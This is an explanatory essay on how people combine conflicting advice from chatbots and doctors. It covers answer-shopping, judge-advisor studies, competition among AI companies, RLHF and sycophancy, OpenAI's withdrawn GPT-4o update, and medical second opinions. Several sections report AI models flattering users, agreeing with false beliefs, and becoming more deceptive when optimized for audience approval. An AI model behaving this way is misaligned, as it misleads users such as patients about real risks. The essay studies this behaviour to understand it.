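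An experiment could change what people hope for without changing what they know. Everyone would judge whether a used car is sound, with the same information and the same payment for judging correctly. A random half would also get a bonus if the car really is sound. Since the bonus depends on the car and not on their judgment, it gives them a reason to hope the car is sound but no reason to say so. If they stopped asking for advice sooner than the others after hearing that the car was sound, or kept asking for longer after hearing that it wasn't, the hope would be the cause.

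The same experiment could compare people who received identical answers, say two objections and one approval in random order. If the hopeful group judged the car to be sound more often, they would be favoring the approval and not just searching longer for it. Asking everyone afterward to summarize the advice for a partner would show how many left out the objections.

Researchers could also use the *strategy method*, common in economics, in which participants say beforehand what they will do in every possible situation and the researchers then carry out the instruction that applies. Here, participants would say whether they would stop or ask again after an approval, after an objection, after two objections and so on. A plan to keep asking after every objection and stop at the first approval would be answer-shopping.

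The strategy method would probably make people look more careful than they are, because few would like signing such a plan and because deciding before the answers arrive is one of the remedies for answer-shopping. A second group would have to ask their advisers live, without a plan, and the difference between the groups would indicate how much the remedy helps.

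## How people weigh several conflicting answers

People who never shop for answers still have to reach one decision from conflicting advice. Psychologists began studying how they do this long before chatbots existed, mostly using questions where nobody hopes for a particular answer, such as the date of a historical event. Even on these questions, people lean toward the advice closest to what they already thought. The patient could therefore have followed the one approval out of three without especially wanting to hear it.

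### How far advice moves people

In a *judge-advisor study*, a person gives a first answer, receives advice, and then gives a final answer. When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the *weight of advice*, which is how far the person moved toward the advice as a share of the whole distance:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose the patient guesses that withdrawal lasts two weeks, gets an answer of six from a model, and settles on three. The patient has moved one week out of a possible four, so the weight of advice is 0.25. It would be 0 if the patient had stuck to two weeks and 1 if the patient had accepted six.

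Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 37% of the way toward the advice when researchers described the adviser neutrally, 32% when the description suggested a poor adviser and 48% when it suggested a good one. If two people are equally accurate and err independently, each should move halfway toward the other's answer. People therefore moved slightly less than halfway even toward advisers they had reason to think were better than average.

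Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisers' reputations form quickly and are easier to lose than to gain. A patient who once caught a chatbot in a mistake might dismiss a later warning from it, even if it has been right many times since.

### Choosing where averaging would do better

Moving halfway toward another person's estimate is the same as averaging the two. *Intuitions about combining opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006) explains why this works so well. Suppose withdrawal lasts five weeks. The patient's guess of two weeks is off by three and the model's six is off by one, so their average error is two weeks. The two estimates average four weeks, which is off by only one. Averaging helps here because the estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, which Larrick and Soll call *bracketing*. If withdrawal lasts eight weeks, both estimates are too low, and their average is off by four weeks,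 the same as the average of their separate errors (six and two).

Someone who could always pick the better estimate would have been off by one week in the first case and two in the second, so choosing can beat averaging. Soll and Larrick (2009) compared the two strategies using a model that accounts for how likely people are to identify the more accurate judge, how much the judges differ in accuracy, and how much their information overlaps. To their surprise, averaging was usually better, but people often chose between their own estimate and the other person's instead.

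An average weight of about 0.3 on advice can conceal differences in how people use it. Everyone could be moving 30% of the way toward the advice, or seven people in ten could be ignoring it while three adopt it completely. In the second case, people would lose most of the benefit of averaging. When the advice is either to stop or not to stop, the nearest equivalent to averaging is a majority vote.

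People do average when their own opinion isn't involved. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* reports an experiment in which participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining two other people's estimates, despite getting identical feedback about past accuracy. Two common explanations for overweighting one's own opinion, that people know their own reasons better than an adviser's and that they think they are better judges, did not explain the results well. The patient might weigh the three answers more evenly by imagining that a friend had received them, though this experiment didn't test that.

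### Several advisers at once

In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky asked 170 students 24 questions about the dates of historical events. After answering them all, the students saw each question again with estimates from two, four or eight randomly chosen other students, and could revise their answers. They earned a bonus for accuracy.

Advice from two people reduced the students' average error by 27%, from 70.4 years to 51.7. Four advisers reduced it by 28% and eight by 33%, so most of the benefit came from the first two. In *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?*, people rated larger groups as more accurate than smaller ones. But the students kept their first answer 38% to 40% of the time, however many advisers they had, even though fewer than 5% of their first answers were exactly right.

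Yaniv and Milyavsky compared the students' final answers with the results of several simple rules. For students with four or eight advisers, the best match was *egocentric trimming*, which means dropping the one or two estimates furthest from one's own and averaging the rest. Suppose a student's first answer is 1850 and the advisers say 1860, 1890, 1900 and 1910. The average of all five is 1882 and the median, or middle value, is 1890. A student who drops the two estimates furthest from 1850 averages 1850, 1860 and 1890 to get 1867, even though 1850 is the estimate furthest from the average of all five.

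The median would have been more accurate than the students' own revisions, however many advisers they had. Removing extreme estimates can therefore be sensible if they are extreme compared with the whole group, not just with one's first guess.

In a second experiment, 75 people received two pieces of invented advice on each question, one close to their first answer and one further away. They gave their own answer a weight of 0.71, compared with the one-third it would have had if they had treated all three answers equally. The weight was 0.83 among the better informed half and 0.60 among the rest. Yaniv and Milyavsky also looked for the single best predictor of each person's final answers. It was the person's first answers for 71% of people, the closer advice for 28% and the more distant advice for 1%.

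The patient's first answer was to stop on Saturday, so the third model's approval was close to it and both warnings were far from it. Egocentric trimming, which means ignoring the advice furthest from one's own view, would remove the warnings. *Strategies for integrating disparate social information* describes a similar effect in which peers who disagreed more with a person had much less influence when another peer confirmed that person's judgment.

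Discounting advice may be a reasonable habit. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that people in these experiments would do better by taking more advice, but that outside the experiments, trusting too readily can turn out very badly. Chatbots tend to support whatever the user is leaning toward, so people have reason to discount the answers that agree with them, but they mostly discount the ones that disagree.

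Drawing on Bonaccio and Dalal's review *Advice taking and decision-making* (2006) and other work, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) conclude in *More Isn't Always Better* that disagreement among advisers can improve accuracy, but can also lower confidence, weaken trust and confuse people. Lower confidence isn't necessarily bad, since a patient who gets two warnings against stopping and one approval ought to feel unsure about it.

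Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) argue in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* that people undervalue independent opinions when these conflict, and put some trust in a consensus even when the opinions aren't independent. As a result, people can be more confident in their less accurate judgments. Three chatbots that learned the same mistake would produce such a consensus, which might reassure a patient more than two doctors who disagreed.

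### A second opinion on an AI recommendation

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested how a second opinion affects people who already have a recommendation from an AI model. In each of three online experiments, people judged whether 20 movie reviews were positive or negative. The model was right about 15 of them. Unlike in a judge-advisor study, participants didn't give their own answer before seeing the model's recommendation, so the results can't distinguish people who followed the model from people who would have agreed with it anyway.

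The experiments measured *overreliance*, which means following wrong advice, especially when one's own first answer was right. The opposite mistake, *underreliance*, is rejecting correct advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that overreliance is a behavior, not a feeling of trust. A busy person can follow a model they don't much trust.

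In the first experiment, 428 people saw either the model's recommendation alone or the recommendation together with another online worker's judgment. When the second opinions came from workers who usually agreed with the model, people followed its wrong recommendations less often, by 12 percentage points, but rejected its right ones more often, by 6.1 points. With five wrong recommendations and 15 right ones, the effect on accuracy works out as

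0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 6.1 = −1.6 percentage points

This is a slight loss, and the experiment found no statistically significant change in accuracy. At these rates, a second opinion would improve accuracy only if the first model was right less than about two-thirds of the time.

Lu and colleagues grouped the workers by how often they agreed with the model, not by how accurate they were. Judging by the agreement rates in the paper, the workers who agreed least were right only about 42% of the time, worse than guessing. People still followed the model less when one of these workers contradicted it, whether the model was right or wrong.

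Second opinions that agreed with the model didn't make people follow it more. When the model was wrong and the other worker agreed with it, participants were still less likely to follow it than those who saw no second opinion. Lu and colleagues suggest that participants may have used overall agreement to judge how good the model was, without working out who was right about each review.

The second experiment, with 516 people, presented the same second opinions as coming from either another worker or another AI model. The label made almost no difference. But the opinions had all come from people, so this doesn't show that a real second model would be as useful as a person.

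In the third experiment, 336 people took part, and those in two of the three groups could request a second opinion. Most never did. Among the 31 people who asked at least once and got opinions that usually matched the model's, overreliance was 47%, compared with 61% among similar people who had no such option. They didn't reject significantly more of the model's correct recommendations. They were slightly more likely to ask when the model was wrong, but that difference could be due to chance. Because the group was so small and the comparison was made after the fact, this is only weak evidence that people use second opinions better when they ask for them.

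Many people in the first experiment also can't have read the reviews properly. The 20 reviews were 280 to 300 words each, or at least 5,600 words in total, and half the participants finished in under three minutes. The results may therefore apply more to people who use advice as a shortcut than to people who think hard about a decision of their own.

### Panels of one, three and five

Tsuchiya and Baba used the full judge-advisor design with panels of AI advisers. Each of their 348 participants, recruited online in Japan, judged 50 cases of one kind, predicting whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s, whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. Participants gave a first answer, read each adviser's prediction and a short explanation, then gave a final answer. Their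 first answers were right 64% of the time on average.

The comparison of panel sizes involved 260 of these people, in groups of 26 to 32. On the income task, the average score was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, the median score rose from 64% to 68%. Panel size made no significant difference to predictions about reoffending. Using five advisers didn't improve results further on any task. The other 88 participants got panels of three with human names, photographs and a conversational style, which didn't change their accuracy or how much they relied on the advice.

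Each adviser was right on 35 of the 50 cases, so anyone who always copied the same adviser would have scored 70%. On the dating task, the typical person scored lower than that even with three advisers. Some participants said they distrusted a machine's judgment on dating, but the result also looks like people's usual tendency to give advice too little weight.

The number of advisers mattered less than whether they agreed. The next table covers three-adviser panels and cases where a person's first answer conflicted with the majority.

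| Task | Kept a right answer when all three were wrong | Kept a right answer when two were wrong | Switched when all three were right | Switched when two were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

When the whole panel was wrong about someone's income, people abandoned about four out of five of their correct answers. When one adviser dissented, they abandoned only two out of five. But dissent also made them less willing to accept a correction. They corrected 90% of their wrong answers when the whole panel was right, but only 46% when one adviser disagreed with a correct majority.

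Tsuchiya and Baba describe the effect of unanimity as pressure to conform, and some participants said they felt they had to go along with a majority. But following a unanimous panel can also be good reasoning, because unanimous panels tended to be accurate and people who followed them often improved their scores. Someone who always defers to unanimous advisers will follow them every time they are wrong, which is complete overreliance in those cases, yet this may still be the most accurate policy available.

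Knowing how much evidence each kind of majority provides helps separate pressure from good reasoning. If the advisers' errors were independent, each vote would multiply the odds in favor of an answer by 2.3 (0.7/0.3), and opposing votes would cancel out. The last three columns of this table show the share of disputes in which people switched to the majority's answer, whether or not that answer was right.

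| Votes | Chance that the majority is right, if errors are independent | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 93% | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 2 to 1 | 70% | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 5 to 0 | 99% | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 93% | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 70% | 30% | 21% | 28% |

A four-to-one majority provides as much evidence as a unanimous panel of three, but people followed it less on every task. They also followed three-to-two majorities less than two-to-one majorities, which provide the same amount of evidence. People seem to react more to the presence of objectors than to the balance of votes. These equivalences are only rough, because the advisers learned from the same data and probably shared some errors.

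When advisers split three to two, people's final answers were not significantly more accurate than their first answers on any task. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and too much information. Part of the reason may be that such a close vote is worth no more than one adviser's opinion, although people did improve after two-to-one votes, which are worth no more either.

People's confidence fell after two-to-one splits on all three tasks, and after three-to-two splits on the income and reoffending tasks. It didn't fall after four-to-one splits, perhaps because one dissenting answer among five looked like an outlier.

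Unanimous and divided panels also came up on different cases, because the researchers didn't arrange the votes. The divided cases may have been harder, so the dissent may not explain all the differences in the tables. On the income and dating tasks, people were less sure of their first answers in the divided cases before they saw any advice, yet they switched less. Unsure people might be expected to switch more readily, so this makes it more likely that the dissent itself was responsible.

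These advisers were very different from chatbots. Each was a decision tree, a simple program that makes a prediction from a series of yes-or-no tests, and GPT-4o turned the tree's main reasons into a few sentences. Participants couldn't choose which advisers to consult, ask for another, or question the ones they had. The advice was the same whatever a participant had first answered, and nothing in the participants' own lives depended on the result. *Seeking advice* notes that research has mostly studied how people use advice once they have it. A person with several chatbots also decides when to stop asking, which might make a single agreeable answer more influential than it was here.

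Chatbots' shared errors could worsen overreliance, because participants were least likely to keep their own correct answer when the whole panel was wrong.

### When a dissent protects

The dissent in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment protected people whose first answers were right. But each question had only two possible answers, so whenever the majority contradicted someone, the lone dissenter agreed with them. That agreement may be what helped, and agreement is just as encouraging to someone who is wrong.

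If adding a dissenter to a unanimous panel changed people's behavior by as much as the first table suggests, people doing the income task would keep 39 more of every 100 right answers but refuse 44 more of every 100 valid corrections. They would gain overall only if the majority was wrong more than 53% of the time when it disagreed with them (44/(44 + 39)). On the other two tasks, the threshold would be about 40%.

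An experienced doctor who disagrees with two chatbots might be right often enough to benefit when a third takes the doctor's side. The patient knows much less about withdrawal than the models do and probably isn't right often enough, so the third model's dissenting approval may reinforce a mistake. If the patient behaved like people on the income task, that approval would roughly halve the chance that they would heed two correct warnings.

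These rates include only people who disagreed with the majority, so they don't cover the reverse case, in which one model warns against a plan that the user and all the other models favor. Protective disagreement is most needed there. Other findings suggest that the user may discount the warning, since it would be the answer furthest from their own, and Yaniv (2006) writes in *The Benefit of Additional Opinions* that people tend to discount dissenters. A drop in confidence might still make the user pause, but only a two-to-one split consistently lowered confidence.

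Users are more likely to heed a warning if it gives them something to check, such as a claim about withdrawal symptoms that they can confirm in the drug's leaflet. Without such a reason, people facing a close split have little to guide them except their first view, which most participants kept after a three-to-two vote.

The patient might also count their own opinion as a vote, so that the two warnings appear to be tied with the approval and the patient's own view. But the patient had already told the models about the plan, and the approval may partly echo that message. According to a 2026 article listed on Jack B. Soll's Duke University page, people sometimes undermine their advisers' independence by sharing their preliminary conclusions. If that happened here, the two-against-two tie counts the patient's opinion twice.

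## Whether competition for users rewards warnings or agreement

The patient's choice may also affect the advice other people get. AI companies compete for users and train their models partly on how users react, so each person who prefers approval to a warning gives them slightly more reason to build models that approve. Competition could have the opposite effect if people leave models whose advice works out badly and stay with those whose advice works out well. Researchers have worked out conditions under which each effect would occur.

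### How rivals with different aims could produce honest advice

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a user can do about as well with several misaligned models as with one that fully shares the user's aims. This holds if some weighted average of the companies' aims comes close to what the user wants, even if no single company is trustworthy.

Let u(a, y) be how good action a is for the user when the facts are y, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be how good that outcome is for company i. The condition, called *market alignment*, is that there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that for every action and every set of facts

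|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

The weighted average of the companies' aims differs from the user's by at most ε, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which action is best.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults models sponsored by rival drug makers. Each company wants patients to do well but also wants to sell its own drug. Suppose there are three drugs, each best for a third of patients. Suppose also, with invented numbers on a scale of 0 to 100, that the best drug is worth 50 points to a patient and either of the others is worth 20. Each company's score is the patient's benefit, plus 45 if the doctor prescribes its drug. Every prescription gives exactly one company the extra 45, so the companies' average score is always the patient's benefit plus 15, which makes ε zero.

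Now suppose the models' advice leads the doctor to prescribe company A's drug to everyone. Patients average 30 points, A scores 75, and B and C score 30 each. If B's model starts recommending the best drug for each patient, the doctor will rely on it, patients will average 50, and each company will sell to a third of them and score 65. B gains 35 points by being honest, while A loses 10 and can't prevent it.

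The proof works in the same way. Whenever the advice is worse than it could be, better advice would raise the companies' average score, so at least one company would gain by offering it. If the average matches the user's aims only to within ε, the argument can be off by ε for the current advice and by another ε for the better advice. This gives

user's expected result ≥ result with a fully aligned model − 2ε

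The guarantee holds in every *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which no company could do better by changing only its own model.

Collina and colleagues prove versions of this for three kinds of user:

- A user who consults all the models gets the guarantee above, provided that a fully aligned model could have led them to their best action.
- A user who gives honest estimates of each option's value throughout the conversation, and then usually but not always picks the best-looking option, does nearly as well as if they had all the models' information. There are extra losses for errors in the estimates and for imperfect choices. The proof also assumes that the user's own information adds less once they know what the models know.
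- A user who evaluates every model and then relies only on the one that gives the best results on average gets the 2ε guarantee without any assumption about how much a conversation can convey.

Relying on a single model after evaluating them all differs from answer-shopping because the user chooses the model for how well its advice turns out over many decisions, whereas the patient chose an answer to one question because of what it recommended.

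Some evidence suggests that meeting the condition is easier than aligning any one model. Collina and colleagues had 100 differently prompted versions of a model rate movies, then compared the ratings with average human ones. The best weighted combination had about 71% less squared error than the best single version, although a simple average did worse than that version. In simulated markets with up to six companies, adding a second company usually helped the user considerably. But these tests used reworded prompts in place of companies with commercial interests, so they are weak evidence of whether the real market meets the condition.

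### Personalized and uniform models

Real companies serve millions of people who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that competition can still serve every user if companies can tailor their models to each one. This requires that each company's aims divide into a separate part for each user, and that some weighted combination of the companies' parts for a given user approximates what that user wants. Then, if any user were getting poor advice, some company could gain by advising that person better without changing its advice to anyone else.

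Competition can fail under the same condition if each company must offer a single model to all users. Suppose company 1 would like user 1 to be well informed but cares more about keeping user 2 uninformed, while company 2 wants the reverse. Since a single model informs both users or neither, each company prefers a model that reveals nothing useful, and neither gains by being the first to offer a more informative one.

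A stronger condition solves this problem. It requires that each company's aims be approximately a weighted combination of the users' aims, and that each company be able to offer a model that is best for all users at once, for instance by revealing everything it knows. Collina and colleagues used survey answers from demographic groups and from models, and found this condition harder to satisfy than the weaker one, with approximation errors about 40% larger.

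Personalization has a drawback that these theorems leave out. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that seeing a user's profile makes models more likely to agree when they shouldn't. What a company knows about the patient could help it explain the risks of this drug, but also guess what the patient hopes to hear.

### A bias that every company shares

The drug makers' biases cancel because each wants to sell a different drug. Suppose instead that every company gained 45 points from any prescription, and that the doctor could also prescribe nothing. Every company would then favor prescribing by 45 points more than the patient's interest justifies, and so would any weighted average of them. If g is a bias that all the companies share, then

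w₁g + … + wₖg = g

because the weights add up to 1. This is an inference from the market alignment condition, not one of the published theorems, but it applies equally to a shared interest in pleasing users.

Suppose the patient gets 70 points from reducing the antidepressant gradually and 50 from stopping at once. Each company gets the same points as the patient, plus 30 if the patient does what they had hoped to do, because satisfied patients come back. If the patient had hoped to stop at once, each company gets 80 points when they do and 70 when they reduce gradually. If the patient will stop at once unless warned, no company gains by warning them, however many compete. Here ε is 15 points, so the theorem guarantees the patient only 40, less than the 50 from stopping at once.

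A company with an interest in warning users could offset other models' bias toward the user. A health insurer that pays for treating relapses might gain by offering a model that warns about them. Existing models do seem to share this bias, since *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found it in all 102 models it tested.

The market alignment condition could also hold if every company tried to serve the user but made random errors. Collina and colleagues calculate how many independently trained models would be enough for these errors to average out. For a choice between two actions with two possible sets of facts, 254 models would give a 95% chance of getting ε down to 0.1, which still allows a shortfall of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fewer models might be enough, but real models' errors are far from independent.

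### Choosing by how an answer feels

The theorems also assume that users choose models by how much good their advice does. Collina and colleagues acknowledge assuming that users make the best possible use of the models and draw correct conclusions from what they learn, and that companies reach an equilibrium that may be very hard to find. On Friday night the patient can judge whether an answer is clear and welcome, but not whether it will lead to a relapse in the spring.

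In the theory, companies care about what users do, not about being chosen, but real companies want subscribers. Competing for subscribers would give companies another reason to offer good advice if people chose by results, but it gives them a reason to please users instead if people choose by how an answer feels.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimized models to compete for the approval of simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened despite instructions to stay truthful. Simulated audiences may be easier to fool than real people, and selling something isn't the same as giving advice, but the experiment shows that models can become more successful with an audience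 while becoming less honest.

Competition could favor agreement even if nobody enjoyed being agreed with. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) analyze a company that only wants its model to look as reliable on the user's topic as it is on the tasks the company advertises. Suppose the patient expects withdrawal to last two weeks and the model's best estimate is four. A more reliable model would rely less on the patient's expectation, so its answers would tend to be further from it. A weaker model can look more reliable by exaggerating the difference, for example by answering five. Cheng and Reshidi prove that if users check every answer equally often, the company does best by exaggerating all of them, but less when users check more often.

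The result changes if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones. Checks tend to hurt a weaker model because its answers are usually further from the truth, so its company has a reason to avoid being checked. The company's best policy is then to move some answers toward what the user already believes, such as saying three weeks instead of four.

People do seem to check this way. The chatbot users whom Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues interviewed tried harder to verify answers that contradicted their assumptions. Someone who asks a second model only after an unwelcome answer may therefore give companies a reason to avoid unwelcome answers. Checking welcome answers just as often would remove that reason, but according to this theory the company would then go back to exaggerating.

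### How votes become training data

Users' preferences reach models more directly through training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers, many times over. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to pick answers that agree with the user, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly.

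*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this. It used 15,000 comparisons from a dataset made by Anthropic, which makes Claude. GPT-4 labeled the answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%, and people also favored truthful answers. When Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against the reward model for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

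Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since checked whether people reward undeserved agreement. They compared the Anthropic dataset, HH-RLHF, with data from Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. Community Alignment collects comparisons from people in five countries to study differences in values. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

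| Kind of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because people are right to prefer an answer that confirms something true. The worrying figure is the 23.4-point gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers to their own questions. The gap on Chatbot Arena also grew from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high, while in HH-RLHF it shrank. Community Alignment shows that comparing answers doesn't have to reward undeserved agreement. The datasets differ in who judged the answers, what they judged and what instructions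 they had, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

Even a slight preference can have a large effect once a developer trains on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze training that multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the training pushes toward high rewards. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer to a false belief gets one reward and every correcting answer gets another, so

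new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and people prefer the agreeing answer to the correction in 55% of comparisons. The standard way of fitting rewards to comparisons then gives the agreeing answer a reward ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, higher than the correction. If β, the weight training gives to reward, is 5, the model will agree 54% of the time after training. If people had preferred the correction in 55% of comparisons, the same training would have cut agreement to 14%.

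Training of this kind therefore amplifies whichever preference people have, and it has little effect where the model already gives the same answer almost every time. In their experiments, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia found that the reward gap predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy.

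Training can encourage inappropriate agreement even without a hand-written reward, if an AI model does the judging and is instructed to value qualities such as supportiveness and empathy. In one small model, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher when the judge's instructions emphasized such values than when they played them down. They chose values likely to cause this, so the result shows that it can happen, not how often it does.

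### Who collects the votes

Votes on Chatbot Arena can shape models as well as rank them. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), 61.4% of the site's data went to companies with proprietary models, and training on such data can raise a model's ranking significantly. The site also let some companies test many versions of a model privately. A company that then releases the version voters like best is selecting for whatever pleases voters, which may be accuracy, flattery or good formatting.

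Public bodies collect preferences too. The French government opened a voting site in October 2024, mainly because there was little preference data in French. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had gathered more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026. Users type any question, read answers from two unnamed models side by side, and can react to individual messages or vote for the conversation they prefer. The site names the models only afterwards. The government publishes the data openly, except for the about 5% of conversations that appear to contain personal information.

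Hiding the names keeps a company's reputation from swaying the vote, but people can still favor an answer because it agrees with them. About 3% of the prompts concern health, and most of those ask for advice. If the patient had used the site, the data would include a Friday night vote for the approving answer but no record of what happened after Saturday. The site doesn't require an account, which protects privacy but makes it hard to ask people later how things turned out.

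Termignon and colleagues intend the data for training models as well as for research. They caution that the site's ranking reflects what its users prefer, not how well models perform particular tasks. They note that the terms for proprietary and some open models let people analyze the models' answers but not train on them. About a third of the 25 people who answered a survey about their use of the data said they mostly used it to train models. None of this shows that compar:IA has made any model more sycophantic. Because the site is open, outsiders can check whether its voters reward undeserved agreement.

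### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' concerns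 and released the update on April 24 and 25. It changed the model's instructions late on April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the old version the next day.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to block releases over problems like sycophancy even when user tests looked good.

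The episode is good evidence that users' approval can mislead a company about whether a model is better. It is weaker evidence about thumbs-up ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and offered only an early assessment of the cause. It also shows that flattery can please users in a small test and still not last. OpenAI reversed the update within days, after watching early use and reading feedback.

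### Why models haven't kept getting more agreeable

If competition steadily rewarded agreement, newer models should be more sycophantic than older ones. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by Conlon and Schwardmann, tests this. The earliest few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 the share of considerations supporting the user has fallen by only 0.24 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The reported p-value of 0.766 implies that an increase of more than about 1.3 points a year is unlikely. An instruction to be more sycophantic raised the share by about 15 points, to a level above that of all 102 models, so companies could evidently make their models much more flattering than they do.

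Conlon and Schwardmann favor the explanation that models already agree with users about as much as users like. Companies also train for accuracy and safety, and the GPT-4o episode publicly showed them the damage too much flattery can do. These pressures could hold sycophancy steady even while votes push it up.

The steady average may also hide changes on some kinds of question. Conlon and Schwardmann tested first replies to 60 standard messages, mostly about money, games and policy. Chatbot Arena voters preferred undeserved agreement most strongly on moral and interpersonal claims, which those messages hardly cover. The test also left out users' profiles and long chat histories.

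The flat trend doesn't support the optimistic theory either, because the models from all seventeen competing companies still tend to side with the user. Competition so far seems to have kept agreement near the level users like, without raising it much or lowering it to what the facts justify.

Warnings are most likely to attract users when people soon find out whether the warning was right. A programmer who ignores a warning about a bug may see the program crash that afternoon and trust the model more. If the patient has withdrawal symptoms on Tuesday, the two models that predicted them may gain a loyal user. A relapse months later would help those models less, because the patient might not connect it with Friday's advice. A company could help by giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it can measure that only among people who stay, and the patient may have left the models that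 gave the warnings.

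## What second opinions achieve in medicine

Patients sought second opinions from doctors long before chatbots existed. Researchers have often counted how many of them got a different answer from the second doctor, but have seldom found out which answer was right.

### How often the answer changes

*Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017), a study by a team at the Mayo Clinic in the United States, compared the diagnoses that 286 referred patients had when they arrived with the ones they had when they left. The two were the same in 12% of cases. In 66%, the final diagnosis was a more precise version of the original, and in 21% it was distinctly different. The Mayo Clinic announced that as many as 88% of patients go home with a new or refined diagnosis. But other clinics often refer patients there because the diagnosis is still vague, so the 21% is a better measure of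 how often the second opinion contradicted the first.

When patients arrange the second opinion themselves, the diagnosis seems to change somewhat less often. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies. In two of them, second doctors confirmed 50% and 57% of diagnoses and changed 13% and 15%. Treatment advice can change more often than the diagnosis. In a study of lung cancer patients, the two opinions differed on 9% of diagnoses and 37% of treatments.

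According to the review's summary, discrepancies could have had a major effect on patients in up to 58% of cases. That figure comes from the lung cancer study, where it is the share of discrepancies (53 of 91), not of patients. The study's percentages imply about 190 patients, so at most 28% of them had a discrepancy that serious.

Newer work shows that these rates depend heavily on the clinic and on what counts as a change. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology*, a 2026 review, reports discrepancy rates from 5% to 69%. In *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions*, a physiatrist and an orthopedic surgeon reassessed 485 patients and agreed with the first surgeon's diagnosis for 53% of them. They agreed that the patient needed surgery in only 34% of cases. *Second opinions for spinal surgery* compares the 53% agreement on diagnosis with 96% in another study.

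Almost none of this research shows that the changes were improvements. Greenfield and colleagues found no study with a comparison group and none that looked for unintended harm, and few studies followed patients to see how they fared. *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology* reviewed 120 second opinions and judged that 13 of them, or 11%, changed the diagnosis in a way that should affect the patient's illness or survival, but it did not observe those effects.

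*Improving the Quality of Care for Cancer Patients through Oncological Second Opinions* describes a German project that recorded whether the first doctor's recommendation matched national guidelines. Guidelines can be wrong for a particular patient, but they are a standard that neither doctor set.

### Why these rates overstate the benefit

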